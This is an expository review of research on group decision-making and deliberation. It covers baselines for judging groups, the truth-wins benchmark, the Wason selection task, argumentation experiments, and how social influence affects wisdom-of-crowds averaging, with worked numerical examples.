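# When group discussion improves collective decisions: shared norms of reasoning, power differences and participation

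## What does it mean for discussion to improve a group's decision?

In group decision-making, several people settle on a single answer, plan or verdict that counts as the whole group's choice. Juries, hiring panels, hospital teams and company boards work this way. Most of them first hold a discussion, also called deliberation, in which members exchange reasons and information. Social psychologists have run experiments on groups for about a century, and economists, organisation researchers and political theorists also study the subject.

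Discussion does not reliably improve a group's decision. Some groups finish with a better answer than most of their members had at the start, while others begin with a good answer and argue themselves out of it. Researchers' overall verdict has also changed with how they measured performance. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *In the Mind's Eye*, describes how early researchers compared people working alone with people working together on word puzzles and arithmetic. The groups generally solved more problems and solved them faster. By the mid-1950s, several psychologists had taken into account the number of people in each group, and by that measure groups looked inefficient.

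### Three baselines

A baseline is the standard used to judge a group's performance. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, show why the choice of baseline matters with an invented example in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups outperform the average individual, but by so little that one would wonder what had gone wrong in them.

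Researchers compare a group's decision after discussion with one of three baselines. The first is the group's average member, meaning the typical result if one member decided alone. The second is its best member. The third is a vote or average of the members' answers, collected separately and combined without discussion.

Suppose three colleagues must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. Working alone, they are right with probability 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The average member scores 0.73 and the best member 0.90. For the majority vote, one adds up the four ways in which at least two of them can be right:

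(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.834

The calculation assumes that the three voters make their mistakes independently. A vote then cancels out some of those mistakes, which is what people mean by the wisdom of crowds. If all three rely on the same misleading report, the vote corrects fewer of their errors.

Suppose the three talk first and are then right 85% of the time. They do much better than their average member, slightly better than the silent vote, and worse than their strongest member would alone. Whether the discussion was worth having depends on what would have happened without it. If the weakest member would have decided alone, talking raised the chance of a right answer from 60% to 85%. If they would otherwise have voted by email, it added less than two percentage points and took three people an hour.

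The best member is an awkward standard for judging a group because the group often learns who that was only afterwards. A researcher who scores everyone and then picks the top scorer has information the group lacked when it decided. The top score on a single task also depends partly on luck, so the same person might not come top again. Falling short of the best member is therefore a serious criticism mainly when the members had some way of knowing whom to follow, such as a long record of past forecasts.

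The gap between the average-member and best-member baselines is large in practice. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. They compared the talking groups with nominal groups, which are sets of people who worked alone and whose results researchers group together afterwards. Talking groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of a nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks and 93% of the conditions, but outperformed the best member in only 5 tasks and 26% of the conditions. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* calls beating the average member "weak synergy" and beating the best member "strong synergy".

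Other researchers test the same people twice. Meslec (2014), in *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, had 333 students rank 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Strong synergy, the group's gain over its best member, was close to zero. Groups that had learned an identify-the-best rule through an analogy beat their top member by about 3 points on average, while groups in two other conditions fell short by about 1.4 and 2.5. Results varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of about nine points, so many groups did better than their best member and many did worse. This design measures the group's actual members, but the group works on a problem that everyone has already tried, so some of the gain may come from practice. Nominal groups avoid that problem but require comparing different people.

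Comparing a group's decision with a silent vote best shows the effect of discussion itself, because the vote already uses every member's opinion. In an experiment published in 1938, Thorndike had people answer questions individually and then answer the same questions in groups. Collins reports in *Group decision making* that the groups were right 66% of the time, against 62% for a majority vote of the individual answers. When most members began with the right answer, the group kept it 79% of the time, and when most began with a wrong one, the group still reached the right answer 44% of the time. Out of every 100 questions, then, discussion corrected about 17 that a vote would have got wrong and lost about 13 that a vote would have got right, and an account of when discussion helps has to explain both the gains and the losses.

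### Process loss and the kind of task

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner described such shortfalls as process loss, the amount by which a group's actual performance falls below its potential. A group's potential is what its members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Later researchers added process gains to account for groups that exceed their potential, so that actual performance equals potential minus losses plus gains.

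The definition of a group's potential depends on the task. On a task Steiner called additive, such as pulling a weight, potential is the sum of what the members can do alone. On a conjunctive task, such as a roped climb, the group can go only as fast as its slowest member. Most group decisions are disjunctive, meaning the group must choose one of several proposals, so its potential is the best proposal any member has. If a third of people can solve a puzzle, a random group of four has about an 80% chance of including at least one solver (1 − (2/3)⁴). *Enhancing Team Performance* gives the general formula and adds that freely talking groups usually fall well below the figure it yields.

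For the three colleagues, the same reasoning gives a higher benchmark than any of the baselines above. At least one of them starts with the right answer 98.8% of the time, so a group that could always tell which member was right would score 0.988. This is well above the strongest member's 0.90 because the two weaker members are sometimes right when the strongest is wrong. In about 15 cases out of 100, only one person starts with the right answer, and in a majority vote the other two outvote them.

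In brainstorming, where the aim is to produce many ideas, whether discussion seems to help can depend heavily on the baseline. In the standard experiment, some participants generate ideas together, while others work in separate rooms as a "nominal group", whose lists the experimenter merges after removing duplicates. The talking groups rarely match the merged lists. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute most of this loss to production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time and the others have to hold back their ideas. Yet when Hu and colleagues asked groups to think up ways of sorting foods into categories, the groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group. These findings can both be true, because a group of three that produces 1.6 times one person's output does better than its best member but still falls nearly half short of what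 three people could have produced separately.

Tasks also differ in whether members can establish that an answer is right. In 1980 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks from judgmental ones, as Levine and Smith (2013) explain in *Group Cognition*. An intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has an answer that members can demonstrate to be correct, and the group succeeds by finding it. A judgmental task, such as a jury's verdict, has no such answer, and on Laughlin's definition the group succeeds by reaching agreement. Tasks lie on a continuum between the two, depending on how well a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Hu and colleagues found that this demonstrability predicted a group's advantage over individuals better than any other feature of a task. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words, where anyone can check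 the answer, and especially badly at a moral reasoning task.

Task difficulty also matters, though less predictably. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) measured gains and losses separately and found that the balance between them depended on how complex the task was. Hu and colleagues also found that when groups had to assign students to rooms under a list of constraints, they gained more over the average individual on harder versions, but in a quick-reaction game the pattern reversed.

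The word "improve" needs more care on judgmental tasks, where nobody can prove an answer correct when the group gives it. If the task is a forecast, researchers can compare the group with all three baselines once the outcome is known. But no later event will show who was right in a dispute about what a town ought to value. For this reason, *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) limits its analysis to groups whose members all want factual accuracy and are arguing about what to believe, not what to prefer.

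Agreement cannot replace accuracy when accuracy is possible. Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, warned that groups often confuse the two. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, also saw a benefit in agreement. He argued that people who helped to make a decision understand it better and work harder to carry it out, so a mediocre plan that everyone accepts may achieve more than a good one that nobody supports. The three baselines miss this benefit because they measure only the quality of the decision itself.

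### Finding, recognising and adopting a better answer

Process loss measures the size of a group's shortfall but does not show where it arose. For a group to end with a better answer than it started with, somebody has to find that answer, the others have to recognise that it is better, and the group has to adopt it.

Groups can fail to find a good answer because the member who would have thought of it was waiting to speak, or because members held different relevant facts and never combined them. Discussion can help or hinder the search for an answer. Maier observed that individuals get stuck in one approach to a problem, and that people stuck in different approaches can help one another get unstuck.

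People recognise the right solution to what psychologists call a eureka problem as soon as someone states it. On other problems, a group may hear the best proposal and think it ordinary, and a proposal that comes up late is even easier to overlook. Maier and a colleague studied discussions in leaderless groups of three or four, scoring each proposal by the number of favourable comments minus the number of unfavourable ones. The first proposal to reach a score of 15 became the group's choice about 85% of the time, whatever its quality, and better ideas that came up later had little chance of serious consideration.

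A group can fail to adopt the right answer even when one member has it from the start. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-person US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, in descending order of status. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that when the pilot had solved the problem before the discussion, the crew failed to choose that solution in one case out of ten, compared with a third of cases when the gunner had solved it. These figures don't show which step failed. The others may have seen that the gunner was right and gone with the pilot anyway, or they may never have considered the gunner's reasoning closely enough to find out.

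A group may also adopt a good answer without recognising why it is good. Hastie and colleagues note that a group asked how many students attend a particular university will defer to the member who teaches there. This is sensible as long as the person they defer to is well informed.

### Three proposed conditions

Three conditions might protect these steps. If members share epistemic norms, which are rules about what counts as a good reason and when a person should change their mind, they can test a proposal in the same way and are more likely to recognise a good one. If gaps in power and status are small, a good proposal should have much the same chance of adoption whoever makes it. And if everyone takes part, the group is more likely to find the best answer, because it hears the facts and ideas that quieter members would otherwise keep to themselves. A condition can affect more than one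 step. For example, a gunner who expects the pilot to prevail may not bother to speak, so a gap in status can also make the group less likely to find the best answer.

Power and status often go together, but the difference matters when deciding what to change. Power is control over outcomes that other members care about, such as their pay, promotion or next assignment. Status is the respect and presumed competence that others grant. A new manager whose staff think them ignorant of the work has power but little status, while a retired surgeon advising a hospital committee may have high status and no power. People may go along with the manager out of prudence while privately disagreeing, but they may sincerely agree with the surgeon and be wrong. A secret ballot would make it safer for staff to vote against the manager, but it would do much less to reduce mistaken deference to the surgeon.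 An aircraft's pilot typically has both power and status, so Torrance's result does not separate their effects.

Speaking and influencing are also different, although one can feed the other. Maier found that a proposal's score depended on how much support people voiced for it, so a talkative minority could determine a group's decision by pushing its favourite. He also reported that a dominant member tends to emerge in leaderless groups by talking more, persuading better or outlasting the opposition, and that none of these is related to skill at solving the problem. Appointing someone leader was enough to make that person dominate. But people can also speak and change nothing. In an earlier experiment by Maier and a colleague, members of leaderless groups who held a minority opinion had little effect on the outcome, even when they were right. Counting speaking turns will identify a talkative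 minority but may miss one that speaks and is ignored. If a director listens to every member of staff for five minutes and then announces a choice made the day before, participation has been equal but the staff have had no influence.

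## How does a group come to adopt a better answer than most members started with?

On some problems, a group will adopt the right answer even if only one member started with it, because the others accept the solution once that member explains it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It is most common on intellective tasks, such as logic puzzles.

### The truth-wins benchmark

If truth always wins, a group succeeds whenever it contains at least one person who can solve the problem. Suppose each person has a probability p of solving it alone, and n people form a group at random. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the group's chance of success is

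P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of people can solve a problem alone, a group of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one solver (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). If the other members simply copy the solver's answer, groups succeed about four times as often as individuals, even though nobody reasons any better. If many more than 41% of groups succeed, some of them have probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If far fewer do, some groups have overruled a member who was right, or never heard from that member.

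*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) applied this formula to an experiment by Marjorie Shaw that social scientists often cited as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. The second is a similar river crossing with missionaries and cannibals. The third, the Tower of Hanoi, involves moving a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

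| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Expected share of groups with a solver | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

On the first and last puzzles, the groups were about four times as successful as the individuals, but most of that advantage disappears when the groups are compared with the benchmark. They beat the benchmark by more than chance could easily explain only on the missionaries puzzle. The benchmark for that puzzle is zero because none of the 21 students working alone solved it, and the true rate among such students was probably a little higher. Shaw credited the groups' success to how members interacted, but with only five groups, her results could not rule out the simpler explanation that some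 groups contained an able member.

Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group might beat the benchmark without anyone reasoning better than usual. Some problems have stages, and different members may be able to solve different stages. In the husbands puzzle, one first has to see that the boat, though it holds three, should carry just one couple, and after that the crossings are repetitive. Suppose 15% of people can manage both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four succeeds if it includes someone who can do both, or one person for each stage. Such groups would succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon picked these percentages to fit her result, so the match is not evidence that her groups worked this way. But Shaw's records of wrong moves are consistent with it: 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and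 none of the groups did.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

A group can adopt a correct answer that few members started with only if those who have it can show the others that it is correct. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for doing so. The members have to agree on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as ordinary arithmetic. They need enough information to solve it within that system. Those who cannot solve it themselves need to know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one. And the member who has the solution needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

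Agreement on a conceptual system is a strict kind of shared reasoning norm, and without it a group can fail even at a logic puzzle. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave Swiss students a problem about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes: if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. One group rejected this answer even though a member had found it. Its members understood the logic but did not accept the assumption that everyone is either married or unmarried, arguing that widowers and people in civil unions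 might be neither.

A group may also fail because it lacks information, either because nobody has the relevant facts or because members never combine the facts they each have. Whether members recognise a correct solution depends on what they already know. Trouche and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem. The problem implicitly required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, the rate at which something turns. They had probably never met the concept of angular speed, so a classmate with the right answer had little to draw on to convince them.

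A member also has to be willing to speak. Trouche and colleagues cite Aramovich and Larson's finding that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves when they were not very confident. Low rank may have the same effect. Demonstrability therefore depends on the people as well as the problem. The same algebra problem can be demonstrable in a group of friends and much less so in a group whose junior member solved it.

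### The Wason selection task

The best-known case of a correct answer prevailing in a group comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to decide which cards one must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

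To test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, most people choose to turn over A and 4, but the right choice is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. The problem suits research on groups because few people solve it alone, but most can follow the solution once someone explains it.

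In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil compared individuals with small discussion groups on this task. Trouche and colleagues report that 10% to 20% of people working alone solved it, against 70% to 80% of those who discussed it. If 10% of individuals can solve the task, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and the groups did far better than that. If 20% can, the chance is 67%, and the groups did only slightly better. The experiment therefore shows that groups nearly always adopted the correct answer when a member had it, but it gives weaker evidence that they also discovered answers no member had brought. In a chapter on argumentation as collaborative reasoning, Moshman accepts that groups can also be less rational than their members, and concludes that respect for reasons and for persons matters for getting the better result.

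People do not expect discussion to help this much. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people to solve the Wason task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. The six studies included American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers, and psychologists who specialise in reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much discussion improves performance, and explaining the answer beforehand or having people solve the task in groups did not correct the error. A manager who makes this mistake may leave a technical problem with one employee when a short meeting would have solved it.

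### Arguments or confidence?

When a member with the right answer persuades the others, either the argument or the member's confidence may have convinced them. People who are right are often more confident, so the two explanations usually predict the same result, but they predict different results when the most confident person is wrong.

Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of arguments from that of the speaker's confidence by putting the arguments on paper. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read a printed justification from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they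 read an argument for the right one. None of the students with the right answer switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

A second experiment used the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick with 215 people online. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed to the right one after reading a single argument. Those more confident in the wrong answer switched about as often as those less confident, 42% against 36%. In a follow-up, Trouche and colleagues reworded the problem so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one person in 26 was persuaded by it. The argument's wording and subject had barely changed, so the participants were responding to its logic.

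Trouche and colleagues then had people discuss the problem in person, where they could show how confident they were. They divided 98 students into groups of three to five and analysed 22 of the groups. Eleven of these included at least one person who had already solved the problem, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a lone solver persuaded people who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had not solved the problem. The analysis left out the group that rejected the right answer over the meaning of "married", but including it would make little difference, with 11 of 12 groups adopting the right answer.

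The students then worked alone on new problems, and their results are further evidence that members understood the answer. To succeed, a student had to solve both a problem like the original and one whose correct answer was "cannot be determined", so answering yes to both would not work. After the discussion, 39% solved both, although only 22% had solved the original problem alone. Many had learned how to solve this kind of problem, but others had accepted the group's answer without learning enough to apply the method again.

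Confidence mattered more in an experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On a third problem, only 8 of 13 did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because they count the second purchase as a loss of €10. Children with the right answer could add and subtract the payments correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they could not explain what was wrong with the other way of counting. In an earlier experiment on undergraduates, the share making the €10 mistake fell from 46% to 12% when the same sums involved two different objects.

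The stamp problem suggests that proving the right answer may not be enough when a wrong answer has an appealing reason behind it. Someone also has to show why that reason fails. Otherwise, listeners hear two arguments that both seem sound, and the more confident speaker may win.

Confidence had more influence in older experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs chose that member's answer. When the more confident member was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. Some of this influence may come from the use of multiple-choice questions, which people can guess correctly without having an argument to give. Trouche and colleagues checked participants' explanations to guard against lucky guesses, but they also chose problems on which arguments were likely to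 prevail. Their results show that people can ignore confidence when an argument is clear, but not how often they do so in ordinary meetings.

### How a correct answer spreads

In a small group, one person can explain the answer to everyone, but in a larger one, people who have just been persuaded need to persuade others in turn. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, studied this process with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in twelve groups of about 19. The students first worked alone, writing down their answer every minute. Then students in half the groups discussed the problem with their neighbours, while those in the other half could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

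The correct answer spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 members had it at the start. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not speed up learning. On the bat-and-ball problem, students improved somewhat while working alone, so in an experiment that only compares answers before and after a discussion, some of the gain may come from extra time to think. The silent groups controlled for this, and they did much worse than the groups that talked.

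Claidière and colleagues next tested whether an argument gets weaker as it passes from person to person. They gave online participants an argument for the right answer to the Paul and Linda problem and asked those it convinced to write their own. They showed these new arguments to other people and repeated the process until they had eight generations. The arguments were as persuasive in the last generation as in the early ones. What people wrote often differed from what they had read and was sometimes more complete, so they seemed to rebuild the argument from their own understanding. In a related test, a vague and incomplete argument persuaded 22% of those who started with a wrong answer, while a complete one persuaded 50%. But 18 of the 26 people persuaded by the incomplete argument wrote a complete one themselves.

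Social pressure alone did much less. When Claidière and colleagues told participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had chosen the correct answer, no one with a wrong answer changed it. When the experimenters told people which answer was correct, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and adding an argument raised this to 78%. Only about a third of the people who accepted the answer on authority alone could justify it, so authority can give a group the right answer without enabling its members to defend it to others.

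They also built a simple model of why repeated discussion matters. In each generation, 10% of people find the correct argument on their own. Everyone else hears an argument from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation and, if it is the correct one, accepts it with probability t. If q is the share of people with the correct argument once it stops changing, then q = 0.1 + 0.9tq, which gives q = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t). When t is 0.5, only 18% end up with the correct argument. If each person hears three arguments instead of one, the share rises to about half, even though the arguments are no more convincing. A person in a discussion can ask for the explanation again or hear it from somebody else, whereas someone who reads one memo gets a single chance.

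### When nobody starts with the answer

When no member starts with the right answer, a group cannot copy it from anyone, but some groups still find it. Three of the 11 Swiss groups without a solver did, as did 6 of 14 such groups on one of the children's arithmetic problems, but only 1 of 17 on another. In one of the Lyon groups, nobody had the right answer at the beginning or end of the discussion.

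Some gains that look like discoveries are cases of "truth wins", in which a member who already has the right answer persuades the others. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, asked 141 staff and students at an Australian university how carbon dioxide emissions would have to change for the amount in the atmosphere to level off. Emissions have to fall until they equal the amount that oceans and plants absorb, because any excess keeps building up, but many people choose a graph in which emissions only level off. Among the 80 people in groups of four, 41% chose the right graph at first. After ten minutes of typed discussion, 75% of the groups did. People who spent the same ten minutes thinking alone did not improve, and most of them wrote nothing down.

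In Xie and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 groups contained someone who had chosen the right graph before the discussion, and 15 groups chose it afterwards. Two groups succeeded without such a member, so two others must have failed despite having one. The formula gives an even higher benchmark of 88%. Discussion helped the average member a great deal, but the groups as a whole did no better than they would have by always following someone who was right. This makes it hard to accept Xie and colleagues' argument that having a member who already knew the answer probably doesn't account for the whole gain. Some members also went along without being convinced. When asked afterwards which graph they would have chosen themselves, only 61% of members picked the right one.

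A larger collection of online discussions shows stronger signs of discovery. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) analysed 500 groups of two to five people who worked on the Wason task alone, discussed it by text and each submitted a final answer. In 44% of the groups where at least one person finished with the correct answer, nobody had started with it. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking in silence, so some of those people may have worked it out on their own during the chat.

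Karadzhov and colleagues also examined which groups improved most. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with a quarter of a point for each card treated correctly, so the usual wrong answer earned 0.5. Average scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Groups whose members started with more varied answers gained more, and group size did not predict gains once they accounted for this variety. Groups that discussed more different solutions also gained more, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Questions asking for someone's reasons were correlated with a wider range of solutions (0.41) and predicted it better than questions about which cards to choose.

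Variety predicted improvement better than the presence of a member who was already right. That comparison is biased, however, because members who start with a perfect score cannot improve, which lowers the average gain of any group that includes one. The study was also observational, so groups that were already reasoning well may have asked more questions and considered more possibilities.

Laughlin and colleagues found a clearer case of groups beating the best individuals in experiments published in 2002 and 2006. The letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and participants had to work out which letter stood for which digit. In each round they proposed a sum written in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed the value of one letter and learned whether they were right. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of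 people working separately, but pairs did not beat the better of two individuals. The task has many steps, and members can check each one with arithmetic. This gives groups many opportunities to combine partial insights in the way Lorge and Solomon described, because one person can suggest a more informative sum while another notices a mistake in the last deduction.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

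The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only secondarily for improving the beliefs of a person thinking alone. This could explain why people who reason badly alone do much better together. As Mercier (2016) explains in *The Argumentative Theory*, it would also account for a difference between how people produce arguments and how they judge them. When people produce arguments, they look mostly for points that support their own side and don't examine them very hard. They are more demanding when they judge someone else's argument, especially one that challenges their view, but they can still recognise a good one.

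Mercier illustrates this with a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers. Martin then points out that she only goes to work twice a week, while he goes every weekday. His first argument was weak because it ignored her commute, but he did not need to anticipate every objection, since Sarah could raise the one that mattered to her and he could then answer it. Two people can examine a choice more thoroughly together than either would have alone, even if neither makes a full effort.

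On this account, discussion needs disagreement to work well. If everyone already agrees, people keep adding reasons for the shared view and have little motive to look for faults in them. Members may end up with more extreme views than they started with, which psychologists call group polarisation. The experiments on logic puzzles fit this account, since people with the wrong answer usually kept it when thinking alone but often gave it up when they faced a good argument.

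The evidence supports the claim about how people reason better than the claim about why reasoning evolved. People may find it easier to notice mistakes in someone else's reasoning, as they do with typing errors, and that would produce much the same results in groups whatever the evolutionary history. Mercier also argues that dialogue is effective only when people share some incentives. But in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, participants learned to solve the Wason task as well from competitive auctions, where their interests conflicted, as from ordinary group discussion. Perhaps bids carried useful information because people had something to lose by bidding foolishly. People can also learn from one another, then, without exchanging arguments in a cooperative group.

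### Questions without a provable answer

Few important group decisions have an answer that members can prove, as the Wason task does. A hiring panel cannot prove that a candidate will do well, and a medical team may have to act before anyone can confirm the diagnosis. Mercier reviews studies of discussion on five less provable tasks: detecting lies, forecasting, solving biology problems, diagnosing patients and making judicial decisions. Groups outperformed individuals on all five, but by at most about 30%, whereas on some logic and arithmetic problems they were up to about three times as successful.

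Part of this difference is arithmetic, since even a perfect group can improve by only two-thirds on individuals who are right 60% of the time. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern, because a group that does 20% better than one person thinking alone may do no better than a vote taken without discussion.

*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately to find a general rule from examples. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a member with the right one cannot always prove it. Groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule. Something similar may happen in a medical team, where a doctor can often show that a proposed diagnosis conflicts with a test result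 but may not be able to show which of the remaining diagnoses is right.

When nobody can settle a question by argument, people rely more on other signals, and on numerical estimates they give more weight to confident opinions. In Thorndike's experiment with factual questions, groups that began with a correct majority still abandoned the correct answer about one time in five, while almost nobody did so in the printed-argument experiments. Sensible arguments can also lead a group to the wrong answer. This may have happened to the 13-year-olds who did worse after discussing the physics problem, since the wrong answer fitted everything they knew. Agreeing on a way of reasoning helps a group only if that reasoning is adequate to the question.

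Many decisions combine parts that members can check with parts that they cannot. Suppose a town council is choosing between a library and a swimming pool. One councillor may notice that the pool's budget leaves out the cost of heating, which anyone can verify by reading it. The councillors may all accept the correction and still disagree about whether swimming matters more to the town than reading. The logic experiments give good reason to expect that discussion will correct the budget, but much less reason to expect that the council will then make the better choice.

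## When does discussion beat combining people's independent answers?

A company that wants to predict next year's sales can ask each person for a private estimate and take the average instead of holding a meeting. For questions like this, where nobody can prove an answer in advance, that average is the baseline for judging whether discussion helps.

### Why averaging works

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, imagine four people who guess the height of the Eiffel Tower as 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. The tower is 324 metres tall, so the guesses are off by 250 metres on average. But the average of the four guesses, 400 metres, is off by only 76 metres, because two people guessed too low and two too high, and their errors partly cancel.

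An algebraic identity gives the exact size of this benefit. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. The variance is a measure of disagreement: the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. For n answers xᵢ with average x̄, and a true value θ,

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

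| Guess (m) | Distance from the truth, 324 | Squared | Distance from the average, 400 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 224 | 50,176 | 300 | 90,000 |
| 200 | 124 | 15,376 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 500 | 176 | 30,976 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 800 | 476 | 226,576 | 400 | 160,000 |
| Average of the squares | | 80,776 | | 75,000 |

Subtracting 75,000 from 80,776 leaves 5,776, which is 76 squared. The identity holds for any set of numbers because each person's error is the sum of their distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross-term. The cross-terms add up to zero, because the distances above the average balance those below it.

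A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever people disagree. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If the four people had guessed 700, 750, 850 and 900 metres, their average would have been 476 metres too high, and asking a hundred more people with the same misconception would not have helped.

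The same identity explains how people can influence one another in a way that makes each person more accurate without improving the group's average. Suppose the four original guessers see their average, 400, and each moves halfway towards it. Their answers become 250, 300, 450 and 600 metres. Everyone is now closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen from 80,776 to 24,526. But the variance has fallen by the same amount, from 75,000 to 18,750, and the average is still 400. To beat the average of the independent answers, a discussion has to move the group's average closer to the truth, not just bring people into agreement.

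### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something close to this pattern. They seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the average of the twelve answers, all twelve answers, or nothing. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

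When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up near the edge of the group's range of answers more often, so anyone who relied on that range would have been more likely to go wrong. Similarly, a manager who sees twelve confident forecasts close together may mistake them for strong evidence if the forecasters have mainly copied one another.

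The students could not exchange reasons, so the experiment gives no evidence that doing so is harmful. They saw a number without learning whether the person who gave it had read a newspaper report or made a wild guess.

Their answers also show that the choice of average matters. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers, but the median (the middle answer in order of size) was 130, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers) was 132. For the four guesses about the Eiffel Tower, the median is 350 metres and the geometric mean is 299, each about 25 metres out, while the ordinary average is 76 metres out. A group that agreed on 350 after discussion would beat the ordinary average but only tie with the median, which needs no discussion.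 Experiments that compare discussion only with the ordinary average can therefore overstate the benefit of discussion.

### What happens when groups talk

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested discussion on a live audience of 5,180 people. A speaker read out eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each one alone. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually. The main analysis used the 280 groups in which all five members had given valid answers.

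The average of just four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 people's first estimates. Answering a second time could not explain the gain, because average answers to questions that groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%. The agreed answers were also more accurate than seven formulas for combining members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence.

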